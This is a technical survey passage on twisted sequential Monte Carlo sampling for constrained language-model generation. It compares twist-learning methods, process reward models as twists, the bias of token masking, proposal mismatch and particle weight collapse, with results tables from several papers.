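Some twist functions need no training, such as the search for the word "enjoy" in *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*. For an arbitrary potential, one can sample M completions of a prefix from the base model and average φ over them. The estimate becomes exact as M grows, but a larger M also takes more compute. The sampler SPS does this for the target proportional to p(x)^α, which favours texts that are already likely under the base model. According to *When are likely answers right?* (2026), SPS amounts to twisted SMC with three approximations: it estimates ψ⋆ from sampled completions, considers only the k most likely candidates and works in blocks.

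Training a network to predict the twist avoids the need to sample completions for each estimate during generation. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) found that using more completions per estimate steadily improved the reward but increased inference time proportionally, so it trained a network to predict the optimal twist in a single pass. Zhao and colleagues compare four ways to train such a network for ordinary language models.

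FUDGE, by Yang and Klein (2021), treats the task as forecasting. The network sees a prefix and predicts whether the finished text will have the desired property. For a potential between 0 and 1, the loss on a prefix s of a finished text x is

−[φ(x) log ψ(s) + (1 − φ(x)) log(1 − ψ(s))]

and its average is lowest when ψ(s) equals the expected φ. The prefixes may come from anywhere, but the base model must write the completions. If another model writes them, the network learns that model's prospects instead.

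Soft Q-learning trains the network to satisfy the recursion. Its loss is the squared difference between log Σₐ p(a | s)ψ(sa) and log ψ(s). For finished texts, the loss compares log ψ(x) with log φ(x). The method treats the next-token values as fixed and adjusts only ψ(s). It can use prefixes from any source and needs no new completions for each one, since information about the ending passes backward one token at a time.

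SIXO, which Lawson and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a classifier to distinguish openings of target texts from openings of base-model texts. An ideal classifier's odds are σ(s)/p(s), which equals ψ⋆(s)/Z by the formula above. Since constant factors don't matter, the odds can serve as the twist function.

Contrastive twist learning, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, compares the target with the intermediate targets that the current twist function implies. Write π(s) for the intermediate target, proportional to p(s)ψ(s). The method minimises the sum of KL(σ‖π) over all prefix lengths, and each training step moves the network's parameters in the direction

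E_σ[∇ log ψ(s)] − E_π[∇ log ψ(s)]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. The first term raises ψ on prefixes of target texts. The second lowers it on prefixes that p and ψ together currently favour. When π matches σ, the terms cancel and training stops. Zhao and colleagues chose this direction of the KL divergence because it penalises a twist function heavily for giving too little weight to prefixes that occur under σ. Such prefixes are the ones that resampling would wrongly prune.

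| Method | What training enforces | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | ψ predicts the final potential | Base-model completions, scored by φ |
| Soft Q-learning | The one-step recursion | Prefixes from any source, and φ on finished texts |
| SIXO | ψ separates target prefixes from base-model prefixes | Samples from σ and from p |
| Contrastive twist learning | p(s)ψ(s) matches the target's prefixes | Samples from σ and from the current π |

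The last two methods need samples from σ, which the sampler is supposed to provide. Rejection sampling can supply them if the base model's outputs meet the condition often enough. Otherwise, contrastive learning uses approximate samples. It runs SMC with the current twist function, which may be poor at first, but weights the finished texts by the true potential φ. It then cuts them into prefixes.

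Exact samples are easy to get in one special case, infilling, where the model must write a passage that leads into a given continuation. Zhao and colleagues let the base model write 25 tokens and treat the last ten as the given continuation. The first 15 are then an exact sample from the target for that continuation. The network takes the continuation as an extra input, so one network works for all continuations.

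### The 2024 comparison

Zhao and colleagues trained twist functions in all four ways and measured how far the twist-induced proposals were from the target, without resampling. They also included two methods that fine-tune the model directly and have no twist function. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, minimises KL(q‖σ), while the distributional policy gradient method (DPG) minimises KL(σ‖q).

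The toxic-story task used TinyStories, a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. The prompt was "Once upon a time, there was a", and φ was a classifier's toxicity probability. The sentiment task used GPT-2 Medium to continue "I bought this" as a one-star review. The infilling task also used TinyStories, with results averaged over 2,000 continuations. Each cell shows KL(q‖σ), then KL(σ‖q), and lower is better.

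| Method | Toxic stories | Sentiment | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.93 / 8.87 |
| Soft Q-learning | 1.52 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 31.35 / 14.96 |
| SIXO | 1.71 / 1.98 | 0.73 / 0.59 | 20.34 / 7.43 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.93 / 19.85 |
| DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.27 / 4.90 |
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.37 / 14.07 |

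On toxic stories, PPO has the lowest KL(q‖σ), which is the divergence it minimises, and contrastive learning has the lowest KL(σ‖q). PPO's low KL(q‖σ) and higher KL(σ‖q) are typical of a sampler that writes suitable texts but neglects some of the kinds that the target contains. Contrastive learning and DPG differ on this task by only about as much as the reported uncertainties. Contrastive learning is best in both directions on sentiment, and DPG is clearly best in both on infilling, where exact target samples were available for training. Zhao and colleagues conclude that DPG may be preferable when such samples exist, and contrastive learning when they have to be approximated.

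The experiment used small models writing short texts, and the ranking of the methods changed with the task. Of the four twist-learning methods, contrastive learning beat soft Q-learning and FUDGE on all three tasks in both directions, but beat SIXO on only two. So the experiment gives stronger evidence that the choice of training data matters than that any one loss is best for a current model.

### When the target is rare

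Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, repeated the toxic-story task with a stricter target by raising the toxicity probability to the power β. At β = 1, rejection sampling accepted 0.99% of stories, and their average toxicity was only 0.38. At β = 10, the average toxicity rose to 0.91, but the acceptance rate fell to 0.06%. Contrastive learning had trouble here because it had few good examples to learn from. The twist function was also a small network, because it has to run at every token.

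To address this, they move the base model toward the target in rounds. Each round fine-tunes the model on the texts that twisted SMC produced in the previous round, then trains a new twist function for the fine-tuned model. The potential must also change to keep σ fixed. If p₁ is the fine-tuned model, the new potential is p(x)φ(x)/p₁(x), so that multiplying by p₁(x) gives the original p(x)φ(x). The stories became more toxic with each round, approaching the target's level with fewer particles.

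By KL divergence, all three learned proposals were further from the target σ than the unmodified base model p was. KL(σ‖q) for the twist-induced proposal fell from 7.97 to 7.03 after one round and to 7.02 after two, while KL(σ‖p) is at most about 6.5. That bound follows from the rejection-sampling figures, Z = 0.0006 and an average toxicity of 0.91, because KL(σ‖p) equals the average of log φ under σ, minus log Z. The learned proposals wrote toxic stories much more often than the base model, yet must have given very little probability to some of the stories that make up the target. At β = 1, the same calculation gives at most 3.6 for the base model, so the contrastive proposal's 1.07 in the earlier experiment was a real improvement, assuming stories of similar length.

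### Process reward models as ready-made twists

Training a twist function for every new target takes a lot of compute, and mathematics already has models that score unfinished work, called process reward models. Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *Rollout Roulette*, put one into a particle filter. The base model writes one step of each solution, the reward model scores the partial solutions, and the filter resamples before the next step. They tested four small models on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and a budget of 64 solutions per problem. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. Weighted best-of-N combines the scores of solutions that have the same answer, and DVTS is a parallel form of beam search.

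| Base model | One answer | Weighted best-of-N | DVTS | Particle filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8 | 47.8 | 52.8 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9 | 59.0 | 65.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6 | 84.6 | 85.4 | 87.0 |

All the methods used the same reward model, so the particle filter's gains over best-of-N and beam search come from how it used that model. It led beam search by seven to nine points with the general-purpose models and by about two points with the two mathematics models. On a second test of 30 harder problems, it led by one or two problems.

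But the reward model does not act as a twist function here. Puri and colleagues define their target as the distribution of solutions in which every step is "accepted", with the reward model's score as the probability of acceptance. In our notation, φ(x) is the product of the scores of all the partial solutions. The weights of a twist function divide the new score by the old one, but the filter omits this division, so a low score in the middle of a solution still counts against it even if later scores recover. The algorithm also resamples in proportion to the exponential of the score, not the score itself. An ablation on 100 problems compared several ways of turning step scores into one number. The product, which fits the stated target, performed worse than a single reward model score for the whole partial solution.

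Feng, Kong and colleagues (2024) stay closer to the theory in *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. Their potential is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and they train a value function by contrastive twist learning, without human labels for individual steps. Because each step has many tokens, they cannot use the twist-induced proposal, so they let the base model write each step.

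With the base model as proposal, ψ⋆ is no longer the best twist. Suppose that the particles before the last step follow the intermediate target exactly. For a hard constraint, the variance of the final weight, relative to its squared average, is then

[Σₛ p(s)ψ(s)] · [Σₛ p(s)ψ⋆(s)/ψ(s)] / Z² − 1

and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that this is smallest when ψ is proportional to √ψ⋆. In the toy model, if the base model writes the second token freely, the square root gives 3.44. Using ψ⋆ itself gives 4.56, exactly as much as using no twist at all. The reason is that ψ⋆ puts only half of the particles on A, where one in ten succeeds, and each of those few successes gets a weight of 10, against 1.1 for successes from B. The square root keeps three quarters of the particles on A, and the weights are then 3.2 and 1.05. Feng and colleagues extend the rule to earlier steps by applying it backward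 one step at a time.

They generated 240 solutions per problem in batches of 40, resampled each batch at most five times, and chose the final answer by a weighted vote. On MATH500, this solved 46.4% of problems with a fine-tuned Llemma-7B and 60.8% with a fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B. Voting on independently generated solutions with the best of three other verifiers solved 43.6% and 55.2%. Part of the improvement comes from better solutions, since an unweighted vote over the SMC solutions also beat one over independent solutions by about three points for each model.

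### Is a correctness score an expected potential?

The meaning of a process reward model's score depends on how the model was trained. Some learn from steps that people have marked as right or wrong. Feng and colleagues show that, under their definition of a correct step, an ideal model of this kind outputs 1 whenever the partial solution can still lead to a correct answer and 0 when it cannot. In the toy model, it would score both A and B as 1, although the base model succeeds nine times as often from B. Such a score removes dead ends but doesn't measure how likely the base model is to succeed from the partial solutions that are left.

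Other reward models learn from automatic completions of partial solutions and estimate how often these reach the right answer. This estimate is the expected potential under the model that wrote the completions. A strong model may routinely finish a solution that a weak one would get wrong, so a score based on the strong model's completions can overestimate the weak model's chances.

Feng and colleagues tried both kinds of score in place of their own value function, using Llemma-7B on MATH500. Guiding the sampler by step correctness did not improve its results. The score based on another model's completions did better, and the value function trained on the base model's own solutions did better still. The square root of that value function also beat the plain value, as expected from the variance argument. The order of the results is what we would expect from the theory, but they cover only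 one base model and one set of problems.

They also found that multiplying estimated values along a solution works badly because it penalises length. Five steps valued at 0.9 each have a product of 0.59, and ten have a product of 0.35, even if both solutions are equally likely to be right. For step-correctness scores, which should stay at 1 for a sound solution, the product did nearly as well as the best alternative. The Qwen reward model that Puri and colleagues used falls between the two kinds of score, since its training data combined automatic completions with annotation by people and models. The results show that its scores are useful for ranking partial solutions, but they cannot be clearly interpreted as ψ⋆ for a given base model.

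An ordinary reward model learns only from complete answers, so its scores for unfinished text have no defined meaning. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tries to make these scores meaningful by adding two penalties during training. One pulls the score of each prefix toward the score of the finished answer, and the other pulls it toward the score one token later. These penalties correspond to the two standard ways of training a value function and are closely related to the FUDGE and soft Q-learning losses. But the trained model estimates expected reward, so for an exponential target it still differs from the optimal twist, as the risky prefix illustrates.

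### Comparing prefixes of the same prompt

A value model can predict rewards accurately and still be useless for resampling. *LatticeSMC* (2026) reports an example from models that generate sequences in chunks. A learned twist function explained 90% of the variance in future reward across prompts, but among particles that shared a prompt, its correlation with future reward was −0.04. The network had learned which prompts tend to earn high rewards. That part of the score is the same for every particle in a run, so it cancels when the algorithm normalises the weights. The remaining differences between particles were noise, and with 32 particles, resampling on them lowered the reward by 0.05 compared with using no twist.

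A better network might not have helped much. For the paper's beat-alignment reward, differences between prefixes accounted for at most 14% of the variation in the exponentiated reward, and the rest came from randomness in how the sequence continued. The optimal twist is then nearly constant across prefixes, so resampling before the end can do little. Sampling several completions for each of a set of prefixes can reveal this before anyone trains a twist function.

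Where the prefix does matter, a network needs information about the particular prompt. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) provides it by giving the value model other attempts at the same prompt, along with their rewards. The attempts show what earns a high reward and how the current policy tends to reason, and they made the model's estimates much more accurate than those of a value model without them. The paper uses these estimates to train language models by reinforcement learning. An SMC sampler could get the same kind of input by finishing and scoring a few texts before it starts, but it would have to do this for every new prompt.

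## Proposal mismatch and the bias of token-by-token constraints

A twist function can only rank texts that the proposal generates, so even an exact twist function helps little if the proposal rarely generates texts that are likely under the target. This is proposal mismatch, and it takes two forms. In the first, the proposal gives too little probability to the tokens required to satisfy the constraint, so most particles fail. In the second, every token obeys the constraint, but the finished texts still appear in the wrong proportions.

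The toy model shows both. With the base model as the proposal, nine out of ten texts that start with A are invalid. Locally constrained decoding masks the invalid second tokens, so every text it produces is valid, but 90% still start with A, when only half should. Masking reduces the chi-squared divergence between σ and the proposal from 4.56 to 1.78, and all of the remaining divergence comes from the first token.

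### The correction for masking

How far masking distorts a given text follows from a short derivation. Let m(s) be the total probability that the base model gives to the permitted tokens after the prefix s. Masking divides each permitted token's probability by this leftover mass:

q(a | s) = p(a | s) / m(s)

Write m₁, m₂, …, m_T for the leftover masses along a valid text x. Multiplying the steps together gives q(x) = p(x) / (m₁ · m₂ · … · m_T). Since φ(x) = 1, the importance weight is

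w(x) = p(x)φ(x) / q(x) = m₁ · m₂ · … · m_T

The sampler already computes these masses to rescale the tokens, so the weight requires no extra computation. Dividing the weight by Z gives σ(x)/q(x), the ratio of how often x should appear to how often it does. In the toy model, m₁ is 1 on both routes, and m₂ is 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. Texts that start with A should therefore appear 0.1/0.18 = 0.56 times as often as they do under masking, and texts that start with B five times as often, which changes the shares from 90% and 10% to 50% each. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example, with success rates of 1% after the first letter and 99% after the second. The first letter starts 90% of texts under masking but 8.3% under the target distribution.

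Masking is the twist-induced proposal for a crude twist function that equals 1 for permitted prefixes and 0 for all others. Loula and colleagues note that the bias would disappear if the check returned the optimal twist ψ⋆ instead of a yes or no. With a yes-or-no check, the weights correct for the bias only when the mask removes tokens. After the first token of the toy model, all weights are still 1, so resampling cannot favour B. If a constraint first rules out likely tokens at position 200, the correction comes long after the particles' openings are fixed.

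### Cheap checks in the proposal, expensive checks in the weights

Masking requires a check on every possible next token, and some checks are too slow for that. A parser can test tens of thousands of tokens at once, but a program can't be run tens of thousands of times per step. Loula and colleagues therefore split the potential into a cheap part, which masks tokens in the proposal, and an expensive part φ_exp, which they evaluate only on the prefix that a particle has actually written. The incremental weight becomes

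w = m(s) · φ_exp(sa) / φ_exp(s)

They tested this on four tasks:

| Task | Cheap check | Expensive check |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference: turn a description into a formal planning goal | Grammar of the planning language | Simulate a correct plan and see whether its outcome fits the goal so far |
| Molecule synthesis: write drug-like molecules as text | Grammar of the chemical notation | Check the atoms' bonds |
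| Data science: write Python code | None | Run the code so far on a test case and look for errors |
| Text-to-SQL: turn a question into a database query | SQL grammar | Check that each column belongs to the table named |

The base model was a 70-billion-parameter Llama for data science and an 8-billion-parameter Llama for the other tasks. All weighted methods used ten particles. The scores below are the share of correct answers, except for molecules, which are scored on drug-likeness from 0 to 1. Each is the expected score of one text drawn from the particles according to their weights.

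| Method | Goals | Molecules | Data science | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
| Masking | 0.086 | 0.189 | – | 0.559 |
| Masking, correction | 0.083 | 0.228 | – | 0.597 |
| Masking, correction, resampling | 0.401 | 0.205 | – | 0.596 |
| Masking, expensive check | 0.289 | 0.392 | – | 0.581 |
| Masking, correction, expensive check | 0.257 | 0.404 | 0.346 | 0.618 |
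| All four (full SMC) | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

Adding the computationally intensive checks to masking alone tripled the score for goals and doubled it for molecules. The goals check, however, uses a plan known to reach the right goal, which an ordinary user would not have. The data science check is more realistic because it tests only for runtime errors, not for whether the output is right.

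Correcting for masking made a smaller difference. It added almost four points on SQL, with or without the expensive check, and about four on molecules without the check. It had no significant effect on goals. Loula and colleagues suggest that the bias of masking may be milder in formal languages than in ordinary prose. Resampling added 16 points on goals, 17 on molecules and 6 on data science, but nothing on SQL. When all tasks used the 8-billion-parameter model, five particles with resampling did about as well as 50 without it, or better, except on goals, where it took ten.

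To find out whether the better scores came from better sampling, they also estimated KL(q‖σ) for each method. This divergence is infinite for a sampler that sometimes returns an invalid text, so they considered a version of each sampler that restarts until its output is valid. Because Z is unknown, they could estimate only log Z − KL, which ranks methods on the same problem but doesn't give their absolute distance from the target. They ran each method 100 times on one problem per task. Leaving out the correction for masking moved the output significantly further from the target. Resampling moved it significantly closer on goals and data science but made no significant difference on molecules and SQL.

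On molecules, resampling raised the score from 0.404 to 0.577 with no clear change in the distance from σ, at least on the problem tested. Without resampling, the score was 0.411 with five particles and 0.389 with 50. With resampling, it was 0.552 and 0.569. Both methods have the same target, so their scores must converge as the number of particles grows, but using ten times as many did not bring them closer. The gap is wider on goals when only the grammar counts, where 50 particles scored 0.069 without resampling and 0.595 with it. In both cases at least one of the two methods must still be far from σ, but we can't tell which from the task score.

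The practical case for the method doesn't depend on this question. On three tasks, a smaller model with full SMC outscored the larger model without it. The smaller model had 1 billion parameters for goals and molecules and 8 billion for data science. The slower checks took between 0.3 and 31 milliseconds per token on average. Particles with more weight also tended to be better answers. On goals, the correlation between an answer's share of the weight and its score was 0.79 for full SMC, and 0.14 when the weights reflected only the grammar.

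### Drawing a valid token without checking the vocabulary

Splitting a constraint into cheap and expensive parts takes work, and many constraints have no cheap part. Lipkin and colleagues found a way to put any yes-or-no check into the proposal. Instead of testing the whole vocabulary, their sampler draws tokens and tests only those. The procedure, called adaptive weighted rejection sampling, has three steps:

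1. Draw a token from p(a | s) and check it. If it fails, remove it, rescale the remaining probabilities and draw again until a token passes. This token extends the text.
2. Keep drawing in the same way, with the failed tokens still removed, until a token passes again. It may be the same one.
3. Estimate the leftover mass as m̂ = (1 − r) / (n + 1), where r is the total probability of the tokens that failed in step 1 and n is the number of failures in both steps.

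The token from step 1 has exactly the distribution that masking would give it. The second pass only estimates the weight, because computing m(s) exactly would require testing every token. SMC can use an unbiased estimate in place of the true weight because the proof that Ẑ is right on average uses only the average of each incremental weight.

In the toy model, suppose A has two continuations, an invalid one with probability 0.9 and a valid one with probability 0.1. In 90% of cases the invalid token comes up first, and m̂ is 0.1/2 = 0.05. In 9% it comes up only in the second pass, and m̂ is 0.5. In the remaining 1% it never comes up, and m̂ is 1. The average is 0.045 + 0.045 + 0.01 = 0.1, the true leftover mass, although the individual estimates are far from it. This noise makes the weights more uneven than exact masses would.

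The computation needed to sample a valid token depends on how strongly the constraint conflicts with the base model. Masking multiplies the probability of every permitted token by the same factor, 1/m(s), so the KL divergence of the constrained next-token distribution from the unconstrained one is log(1/m(s)). A plain rejection sampler, which may draw the same failed token again, needs 1/m(s) draws on average, the exponential of that divergence. Removing each failed token before drawing again can make this number much smaller. An invalid token with probability u then comes up before any valid one with probability u/(u + m(s)). If m(s) is 0.01 and a single invalid token holds the other 0.99, the sampler wastes about one check, where plain rejection would waste 99. If 99,000 invalid tokens share the 0.99 equally, it also wastes about 99. The number of wasted checks therefore depends on how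 many invalid tokens are individually about as likely as all the valid ones together, and there are usually few of these.

On a benchmark of more than 400 text patterns, the sampler typically checked two or three tokens per step, from a vocabulary of over 100,000. Without the weights, it generated a text in 0.13 seconds, compared with 6.9 seconds for full masking. It matched the pattern as often as full masking did. Steps with a higher KL divergence took more checks, so the method runs faster with models that already tend to satisfy the constraint.

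The next table gives the share of correct outputs on five tasks, except that molecules are again scored by drug-likeness. The last two rows differ mainly in the proposal. "Weights only" draws tokens from the base model and drops particles that break the constraint, while the method in the last row applies the same constraint as it draws tokens. The last row used five particles, and the two rows above it used ten each.

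| Method | SQL | JSON | Goals | Molecules | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.032 | 0.150 | 0.570 |
| Constrained tokens, no weights | 0.569 | 0.781 | 0.180 | 0.568 | 0.993 |
| Check finished texts only | 0.600 | 0.845 | 0.205 | 0.539 | 0.781 |
| SMC, weights only | 0.596 | 0.866 | 0.479 | 0.549 | 0.796 |
| SMC, constrained proposal | 0.608 | 0.903 | 0.528 | 0.568 | 0.990 |

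Patterns show the first form of mismatch most clearly. The base model often fails to write the tokens a pattern requires, and ten correctly weighted particles don't make up for this. Lipkin and colleagues report that on patterns and molecules, a single particle with the constrained proposal beat tens of particles without it. The constrained proposal was slower on SQL, where five particles with it took 5.3 seconds per query, against 2.9 seconds for ten particles with weights only, but the five particles were faster on goals and molecules.

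The weights themselves improved the results on SQL, JSON and goals, but made no difference on molecules and patterns. Lipkin and colleagues explain that on these two tasks the check permits a prefix only if it can be continued into a valid text, so masking never leads to a dead end. The same is true of the toy model, where masking still gets the proportions badly wrong. The pattern benchmark scores only whether the text matches, so a sampler could score 100% however far its distribution was from σ. The lack of improvement shows that the correction was unnecessary for producing valid output, but the bias could still have been large.

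### Proposals that look ahead

Both ways of masking check whether a valid continuation exists, but not how long or how likely it is. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses these two gaps in turn.

Generation stops after a fixed number of tokens, so a model writing JSON can open one bracket after another, each of them permitted, and run out of tokens before it closes them. One way to prevent this is to express the constraint as a finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that reads a text token by token and accepts or rejects it at the end. Working backward from the last position, the method computes which states can still reach acceptance in exactly the number of tokens left, and masks every token that leads to any other state. On a function-calling benchmark with a limit of 128 tokens, ordinary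 masking with 16 particles satisfied the JSON constraint in 95.4% of cases, and the stricter mask satisfied it in all of them. The stricter mask slowed generation by 10% compared with an unconstrained model, and ordinary masking slowed it by 8%.

To take likelihood into account, they need an approximation of ψ⋆, and they get it from a simpler model. A hidden Markov model (HMM) moves among a fixed number of hidden states, and its current state alone determines the probabilities of the next token and the next state. It therefore has the bounded summary of the past that a language model lacks, and one can compute exactly how likely it is to satisfy an automaton's constraint from any prefix. The base model first writes 2 million texts, on which they train an HMM with up to 16,384 states. The proposal then combines the two models:

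q(a | s) ∝ p(a | s)^λ · h(a | s)^(1−λ)

where h is the HMM's next-token distribution given that the constraint will be met, and λ is a tuned number between 0 and 1. The HMM is a poor language model, but the importance weights correct for its errors. They can't do so with a single particle, and the results on 500 text-to-SQL problems reflect this:

| Proposal | 1 particle | 4 particles | 8 particles |
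|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary masking | 59.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Masking within the token limit | 59.0% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
| HMM look-ahead | 56.2% | 67.9% | 69.1% |

With eight particles, the HMM was no better than the stricter mask and solved only about ten more problems than ordinary masking. It also made generation 3 to 10 times slower than unconstrained generation, depending on the HMM's size. On function calls, two particles with the largest HMM reached 69.2% accuracy, while 16 particles with ordinary masking reached 69.7%. If time grows in proportion to the number of particles, these two options take roughly the same time. The evidence so far favours the stricter mask, which adds almost no overhead, and supports using the HMM mainly where memory or other constraints limit the number of particles.

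Look-ahead also depends on the type of automaton. In a deterministic automaton, each text follows one path through the states, but the automaton can be enormous. For the SQL grammar, building one at the token level ran out of memory, while a nondeterministic automaton needed about 32,000 states. A nondeterministic automaton may have several paths for the same text, so adding up probabilities over its paths counts some texts more than once. Dang and colleagues accept this error and use the weights to correct it. Sun and Meel (2026), in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, avoid it by assigning each continuation to one path. Counting the accepted continuations exactly is #P-complete, so they estimate the total from random samples and prove that polynomial time is enough to keep the error within a chosen tolerance. This error is measured relative to exact look-ahead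 with the HMM, so a sampler would still need importance weights to correct for the difference between the HMM and the language model.

### Controlling sentence structure

Natural-language grammar is harder to enforce than SQL syntax because no simple set of rules determines which next words are permitted. Xefteri and colleagues let the user specify a complete syntax tree with question marks in place of the words, which the model then fills in. The potential φ is the probability that a neural parser assigns to the requested tree. For unfinished sentences, the twist function is a second parser that uses only the words so far.

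They compared two proposals. One was the base model. The other multiplied the base model's probabilities by those of a small word model that is given the parts of speech the tree requires at the current and next positions. The F1 scores below measure, from 0 to 100, how well the sentence's actual structure matches the requested one.

| Method | GPT-2 large |
|---|---|
| One sample from the base model | 12.31 |
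| SMC, base model as proposal, 20 particles | 28.26 |
| SMC, part-of-speech proposal, 6 particles | 93.69 |

Llama 3 8B rose from 35.33 to about 93 with the same kind of proposal. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 53.27 when its prompt included five examples and 70.17 when the prompt contained a sentence with the right structure. Both SMC rows used the same twist function and target, so most of the improvement came from the proposal. With the better proposal, importance sampling without resampling also produced nearly perfect structure, which suggests that resampling could add little.

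The part-of-speech proposal made the outputs repetitive, especially with GPT-2, because the word model, which learned from a corpus of parsed English sentences, narrowed the vocabulary so much. The F1 score does not measure this loss of variety.

### Texts that the proposal never writes

Reweighting changes how much each particle counts but can't add a text that no particle contains. When the proposal gives a text probability zero, Xefteri and colleagues call the result a "false zero". A word list that leaves out a usable word creates false zeros, and so does a proposal that keeps only the 50 most likely tokens when the target includes the rest. Checks on unfinished texts also create them if they reject a prefix that has a valid completion.

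A very small probability has much the same effect in practice. Suppose half of the target's probability lies on texts starting with B, and the proposal picks B with probability 0.001. Then 100 particles miss B in 90% of runs, and 1,000 particles miss it in 37%. In those runs, the effective sample size does not show that B is missing. Loula and colleagues cite a result that the number of particles needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with KL(σ‖q). Other bounds use action-level coverage, the largest ratio of the target's probability of a next step to the base model's.

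In *LatticeBridge*, Alpay and Kilictas (2026) steered a small recurrent language model to include up to three given phrases in a text. Drawing from the base model and reweighting made the particles collapse quickly, so their proposal favoured tokens that made progress on a phrase. With 96 particles, 75.8% of sentences built from everyday concepts contained every phrase, while the best of 16 ordinary samples never did. On biographies, which involve more varied names and values, the figure was 2.3%. It was this low even though the method also copies the most advanced particles at fixed intervals, which makes it a search method and not an exact sampler.

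Mixing a share of the base model into the proposal at every step removes the false zeros, because every token the base model might produce stays possible. But the proposal can still be very unlikely to produce a given text. If a text needs ten tokens that only the base model's share can supply, and that share is 10%, the chance of drawing from it all ten times is one in ten billion, before counting how unlikely each token is under the base model.

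## Weight collapse and loss of diversity

Even if the proposal can generate every text that has positive probability under the target, a run with N particles can lose some of those texts. One particle's weight may become much larger than the others, or resampling may drop every particle with a particular opening. Papers call several of these outcomes "collapse", although they show up differently in the effective sample size and need different fixes.

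### Four kinds of collapse

| State | The particles | ESS |
|---|---|---|
| Weight collapse | Different texts, with nearly all the weight on one or a few | Close to 1 |
| Impoverishment | Copies of a few texts, with equal weights | N, just after resampling |
| Shared ancestry | Different endings on the same early prefix | Anything from 1 to N |
| Total failure | Every weight is zero | Undefined (zero divided by zero) |

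Giannone and colleagues give an example of weight collapse, also called degeneracy, in which four particles have weights of 0.96, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01. The effective sample size (ESS) is 1.08. Multinomial resampling then produces four copies of the first particle 85% of the time. In those cases, the ESS rises to its maximum of 4 even though all four particles now contain the same text, a loss of diversity called impoverishment.

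From then on the copies draw different tokens, and a few hundred tokens later they may be four quite different texts with the same opening. If that opening contains a wrong assumption, all four texts build on it, and later resampling cannot bring back the three openings that the sampler dropped.

With a hard constraint, every particle can fail. In the toy model, this happens in 14% of runs if ten particles come from the base model and the sampler checks the constraint only at the end. Resampling can't help because there is no valid particle to copy, so the program has to report a failure or start again. Failed runs still count toward the estimate of Z, with a value of zero, and leaving them out would raise the average estimate from 0.18 to 0.21.

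### Why long texts cause weight collapse

Without resampling, a particle's weight is the product of its incremental weights, so its log-weight is a sum with one term per token. Such a sum is often roughly normal. If its variance grows by v per token, the log-weights have variance vt after t tokens, and the formulas for a log-normal distribution give

(average weight)² / (average squared weight) = exp(−vt)

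With many particles, this ratio is ESS/N. For v = 0.1, it is exp(−5), or 0.7%, after 50 tokens. That would give 32 particles an effective size of 0.2, so in practice they act as one. Keeping an ESS of 10 would take about 1,500 particles for 50 tokens and about 220,000 for 100 tokens.

In a single run with 32 particles, the computed ESS would typically be about 4. This looks less alarming because 32 draws rarely include the largest weights. Under the log-normal assumption, half of the target's probability lies on the 1.3% of texts with the highest weights, and two out of three runs contain none of these texts.

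### What resampling costs

Resampling makes the weights equal again, so the ESS depends only on the variance accumulated since the last resampling. If the variance grows by 0.1 per token, the ESS falls to half of N, the usual threshold for resampling, after about seven tokens. A sampler using that threshold would therefore resample about seven times in 50 tokens, and its ESS would never come near 1.

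Resampling counters weight collapse but leaves the particles with fewer distinct ancestors. Under multinomial resampling, the chance that two new particles are copies of the same parent is the sum of the squared normalised weights, which equals 1/ESS. With 32 particles and an ESS of 16 at each resampling, this chance is one in sixteen. The chance that two particles descend from the same starting particle is 36% after seven resamplings and 99% after about 72, which corresponds to 500 tokens. The 32 texts then differ in their later parts, but almost all of them have the same opening.

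Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling*, measured both effects on 60 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Their sampler used Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to generate 16 reasoning paths of up to about 16,000 tokens. The target was proportional to p(x)^α with α = 1.005, which slightly favours texts with high probability under the base model. They then drew 32 candidate answers from these paths. In the table, "founders" are starting particles that still have a descendant at the end, and accuracy is the chance that the selected answer is right.

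| Sampler | ESS/N | Founders left | A correct candidate exists | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (α rises gradually) | 0.77 | 8.2 | 78.3% | 74.6% |
| Full α from the first token | 0.77 | 7.1 | 77.8% | 71.7% |
| No resampling | 0.25 | 16 | 80.0% | 72.1% |

The first two samplers have the same final ESS, although one has lost one more founder than the other. Without resampling, all 16 founders survive, but the weights are so uneven that the selected answer is right less often. The differences in accuracy are small, since each problem counts for 1.7 percentage points, but they are in the direction the calculation predicts.

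### Overconfident reward models

A process reward model can cause collapse early in a solution, when there is little evidence about which particles will succeed. Giannone and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to score the first 1,000 tokens of solutions to 128 MATH500 problems, then compared the scores with the estimated probability that the full solution would be correct. The scores were consistently too high, and a weaker reward model overestimated by more.

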